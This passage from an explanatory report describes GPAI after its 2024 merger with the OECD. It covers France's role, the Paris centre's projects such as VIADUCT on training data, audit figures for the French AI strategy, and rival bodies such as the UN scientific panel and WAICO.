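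According to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025), the OECD coordinates policy projects, on which governments agree, under the GPAI brand, while the centres run more exploratory, practical projects under a secondary, affiliated brand. This gives Inria some freedom, since it does not have to wait for 44 governments to agree before it tries something. But practical projects had been GPAI's main business, and many of them now have to use the secondary brand.

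The centres responded by working together more closely. On 14 October 2024, the heads of the Paris and Montreal centres and representatives of the Tokyo centre presented a joint strategy at an OECD meeting, according to CEIMIA's *In the spotlight* (2025).

The French government's position was weak at first because it had no seat on the Steering Group. For the rest of 2024, the concept note gave the government seats to the countries then on GPAI's Steering Committee and those leading the OECD's working party on AI governance. These included Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not France. Inria held the only French seat until the Plenary chose a new group for 2025.

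Macron nevertheless supported the merger. He met the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, in Ottawa six days after Wyckoff's article appeared. Their joint statement, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) as the *Canada – France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not address Wyckoff's criticisms. They hoped that the new model would make joint research easier, narrow the global digital divide and help countries discuss standards and make their AI regulations compatible. The last aim suits the OECD better than it suited the old GPAI, which had no mandate to make policy.

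Inria was positive too, describing the merger in a job notice as a new phase that strengthened GPAI's impact. In the same notice, Inria still described GPAI as "inspired by" the IPCC. The comparison has some basis, because governments also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, line by line. But scientists draft those summaries, while the OECD Secretariat drafts GPAI's official reports.

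## What place does GPAI have in French AI policy now?

GPAI has a modest place in French AI policy in late 2026. France is one of its 46 member countries and pays for the Paris centre, which runs practical projects. But the government has put far more political effort into a summit and new institutions of its own. Other bodies now write the kind of scientific assessment Macron first wanted from an IPCC for AI.

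### Members and work since 2025

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI's 44 existing member countries in February 2026, according to the OECD. The European Union also takes part, but the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* counts it separately. NICT's *What is GPAI?* gives 46 "countries and regions" for April 2026, although its list has 47 entries because it includes the EU.

France had hoped GPAI's membership would grow faster. At an informal meeting of GPAI ministers in Paris in February 2025, Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda said they were interested in joining, according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Of these seven countries, only Malta had joined by April 2026.

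An applicant must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, be able to nominate qualified experts, and show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad. France could have vetoed Saudi Arabia's admission. That Saudi Arabia was admitted suggests the members interpret the human rights condition generously.

Digital Today reported that South Korea and Singapore are co-chairs for 2026. Their ministers led a Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, and the Plenary met at OECD headquarters in Paris from 9 to 11 June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026).

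The priorities in the co-chairs' summary of the New Delhi meeting (GPAI, 2026) are mostly the kind of work the OECD does. They include tracking national policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, and building a toolkit for governments writing AI policies. Another is the reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. In *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD has begun to analyse what organisations submitted under the second version of the system.

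Ministers also wanted more analysis of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. In September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), which it lists under GPAI. The paper draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors. The New Delhi summary has one sentence on the three centres, covering their pilots, challenges and work with young people.

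### The Paris centre after the merger

Inria runs the Paris centre as part of its AI Programme, which coordinates research, technology transfer and public policy support on behalf of the state, according to an Inria job notice. Inria has dropped GPAI from the centre's name and now calls it the Centre of Expertise for International Cooperation on AI. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* lists Aurélie Simard as the centre's executive director.

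The Paris, Montreal and Tokyo centres share a 2026 work plan of nine projects under the label "GPAI Associated Projects". They look for ideas at a yearly workshop. In May 2025, over 170 people met in Tokyo and designed projects in twelve groups, according to the OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*. CEIMIA led the 2026 workshop in Brazil, which had 75 participants from over fifteen countries (CEIMIA, 2026).

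Two of the new projects for 2026 build on the Tokyo workshop. One will develop datasets and models for languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. The other, "Living labs for impact", revives the Living Lab from the group on the future of work. The centres want a virtual platform to collect, test and share good practice in using AI. It could easily become another library, because its planned contents are again mostly reference material, such as use cases, training initiatives and governance frameworks.

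Inria's contribution to the centres' student programme is the AI Grand Challenge, an international competition on the future of higher education. The organisers plan to send the final report to the OECD and the French higher education ministry, according to LIRAES, a Paris research unit with a member on the scientific committee. Few GPAI projects have had a named recipient in the French government.

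### VIADUCT, a project on training data

The best-documented recent work from the Paris centre is VIADUCT, a project on the data that developers use to train AI. It tries to connect them with organisations that hold useful data, such as news archives or hospital X-rays. In 2025, the project held 25 interviews and two workshops with data holders, developers, intermediaries and other experts.

*From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers came to depend on scraping, the automated copying of online content, often without permission or payment. It names Inria's own OSCAR text collection among the datasets derived from scraped pages. Data holders have responded with more than fifty lawsuits and with technical barriers. Developers also increasingly need specialised data from private databases, whose owners are reluctant to share it because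 they fear losing control of it and getting little in return.

EU law makes this harder to solve because it treats copyrighted works, personal data, trade secrets, public sector data and open data differently, and one dataset can fall into several of these categories. For copyrighted works, it allows automated analysis for commercial purposes unless the owner opts out. But owners have no standard way to opt out, and they can't easily tell whether a developer has respected their choice, since developers rarely disclose their training data. The rules also don't provide for owners who would allow their work to be used in return for payment.

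Constantin and colleagues also found drawbacks in the existing remedies. Privacy-protecting techniques need a lot of computing power, licences involve complicated contracts, and nobody can yet trace at scale how much each data holder contributed to a model and pay them accordingly. The report therefore proposes testing different arrangements in actual data-sharing projects. It is useful groundwork, but it includes no such tests, and it covers only EU law, which limits its value to an organisation with members on six continents.

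VIADUCT also shows how the affiliated label works. Two OECD divisions reviewed the report, but Inria published it without asking GPAI's members to approve it. The OECD then posted a summary, *Rethinking AI data*, on its website with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. This arrangement let Inria publish faster and reach an international audience without committing any government.

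In April 2026 the French Senate passed a bill that would create a legal presumption that AI providers have used cultural content, according to *L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report on AI in business (Michallet and Garnier, 2026). The bill addresses the same lack of disclosure, but VIADUCT is unlikely to have prompted it, because the bill followed a Senate report from July 2025, five months before Inria's.

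### What the reviews of French strategy say

The French state spent €1.3 billion on the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, mainly to strengthen research. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, it planned €1.1 billion to spread AI through the economy, a third less than it had first announced. Only 35% of that money had been used by the end of June 2025. These figures come from the national audit court's report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Cour des comptes, 2025). In February 2025, Macron announced a third phase, whose aims include bringing AI to more businesses, regions and citizens.

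Michallet and Garnier repeat the court's figures, which total €2.4 billion, and criticise the government for leaving the strategy without a national AI coordinator between July 2025 and March 2026. The vacancy may also have mattered for GPAI, since Renaud Vedel had connected its programme to French strategy when he was coordinator, and nobody held the post when GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi.

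The Cour des comptes gives GPAI only two sentences in its account of France's multilateral work. It credits France with initiating the collaboration between GPAI and the OECD in 2023, describes the result as one of the main bodies in international AI governance, and notes that the three centres signed a cooperation agreement in 2024. GPAI's own account of the merger does not single out France. Both accounts could be true if France suggested closer cooperation during the failed hosting talks of 2023, but the court gives no details, and it does not say in this passage what GPAI has achieved for France.

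Michallet and Garnier's summary of France's international role cites the Paris summit, a coalition on sustainable AI and a European alliance for language and cultural data, but does not mention GPAI.

### Where France put its diplomatic effort

In March 2024, the month GPAI's members chose to join forces with the OECD, France's government-appointed AI Commission made a much larger proposal, for a World AI Organisation and an international fund for AI in the public interest. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission with the economist Philippe Aghion, then became Macron's special envoy for the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

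The summit brought together representatives of more than 100 countries. It led to a version of the fund, called Current AI, but not to the World AI Organisation. Current AI is a foundation based in Paris with an initial €400 million for projects such as multilingual AI and the controlled sharing of data in health, education and science. These subjects overlap with the Paris centre's, but Current AI has money for grants.

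GPAI had a small part in the summit. The government's list of about sixty results, published on info.gouv.fr, includes the informal ministerial meeting and a "Global AI Trust Challenge" run by the OECD. Sixty-four countries and international organisations, including China, India and the African Union, supported the main declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom, both GPAI members, did not sign it.

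Three months later, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères wrote that international governance should be organised around existing formats such as GPAI or the UN, and that France wanted to avoid fragmentation. This position is easier to reconcile with the summit than with the commission's report. Current AI pays for projects and the coalition on sustainable AI promotes cleaner technology, so neither competes directly with GPAI in governing AI. The commission's proposed World AI Organisation would have done so, but the ministry did not mention it. The ministry also left Inria out of its list of French bodies that deal with AI internationally, though the list covers only government departments and diplomatic posts.

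Besides its work on GPAI, Inria belongs to INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, through which France takes part in an international network of AI safety institutes. The Cour des comptes describes France as the only EU country in that network.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, seven years after using its previous one to win support for GPAI. AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to develop and use AI without depending on foreign suppliers, dominated discussions at the June summit in Évian, according to the AI Alliance (2026), an industry group. This is weak evidence of what the leaders discussed, because it comes from a press release promoting one of the group's own projects. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an international centre on AI in defence, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden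 join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre is meant to share good practice and develop practical solutions. GPAI describes its own work in similar terms, but none of the priorities its ministers set in New Delhi concerned defence.

### Who does the IPCC's job for AI?

Two newer initiatives resemble the panel that France and Canada proposed in 2018 more closely than GPAI does. Governments commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. They review evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, but do not recommend policies. Some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers, but the writers kept control of the text. The second is the Independent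 International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, also without prescribing policy. GPAI has a broader mandate that includes publishing policy guidance and running practical projects. But its member governments must approve its official reports by consensus, which makes it less suited to independent assessment.

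The UN panel also answers to nearly every country in the world, as the IPCC does. This has a political drawback, because the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. GPAI still includes both the United States and France, but not China.

China has meanwhile gained an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The article reports that WAICO's members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach", but mentions no test of shared democratic values like the one GPAI's founders adopted. The signatories include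 Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia also belong to GPAI, so they evidently see no need to choose between the two organisations.

GPAI lets France work with countries that accept the OECD AI Principles, including the United States, while the UN and summits like the one in Paris let it deal with China as well. China could in theory apply to join GPAI, and as a G20 member it has already endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, but any one of the 46 member countries could block its application.
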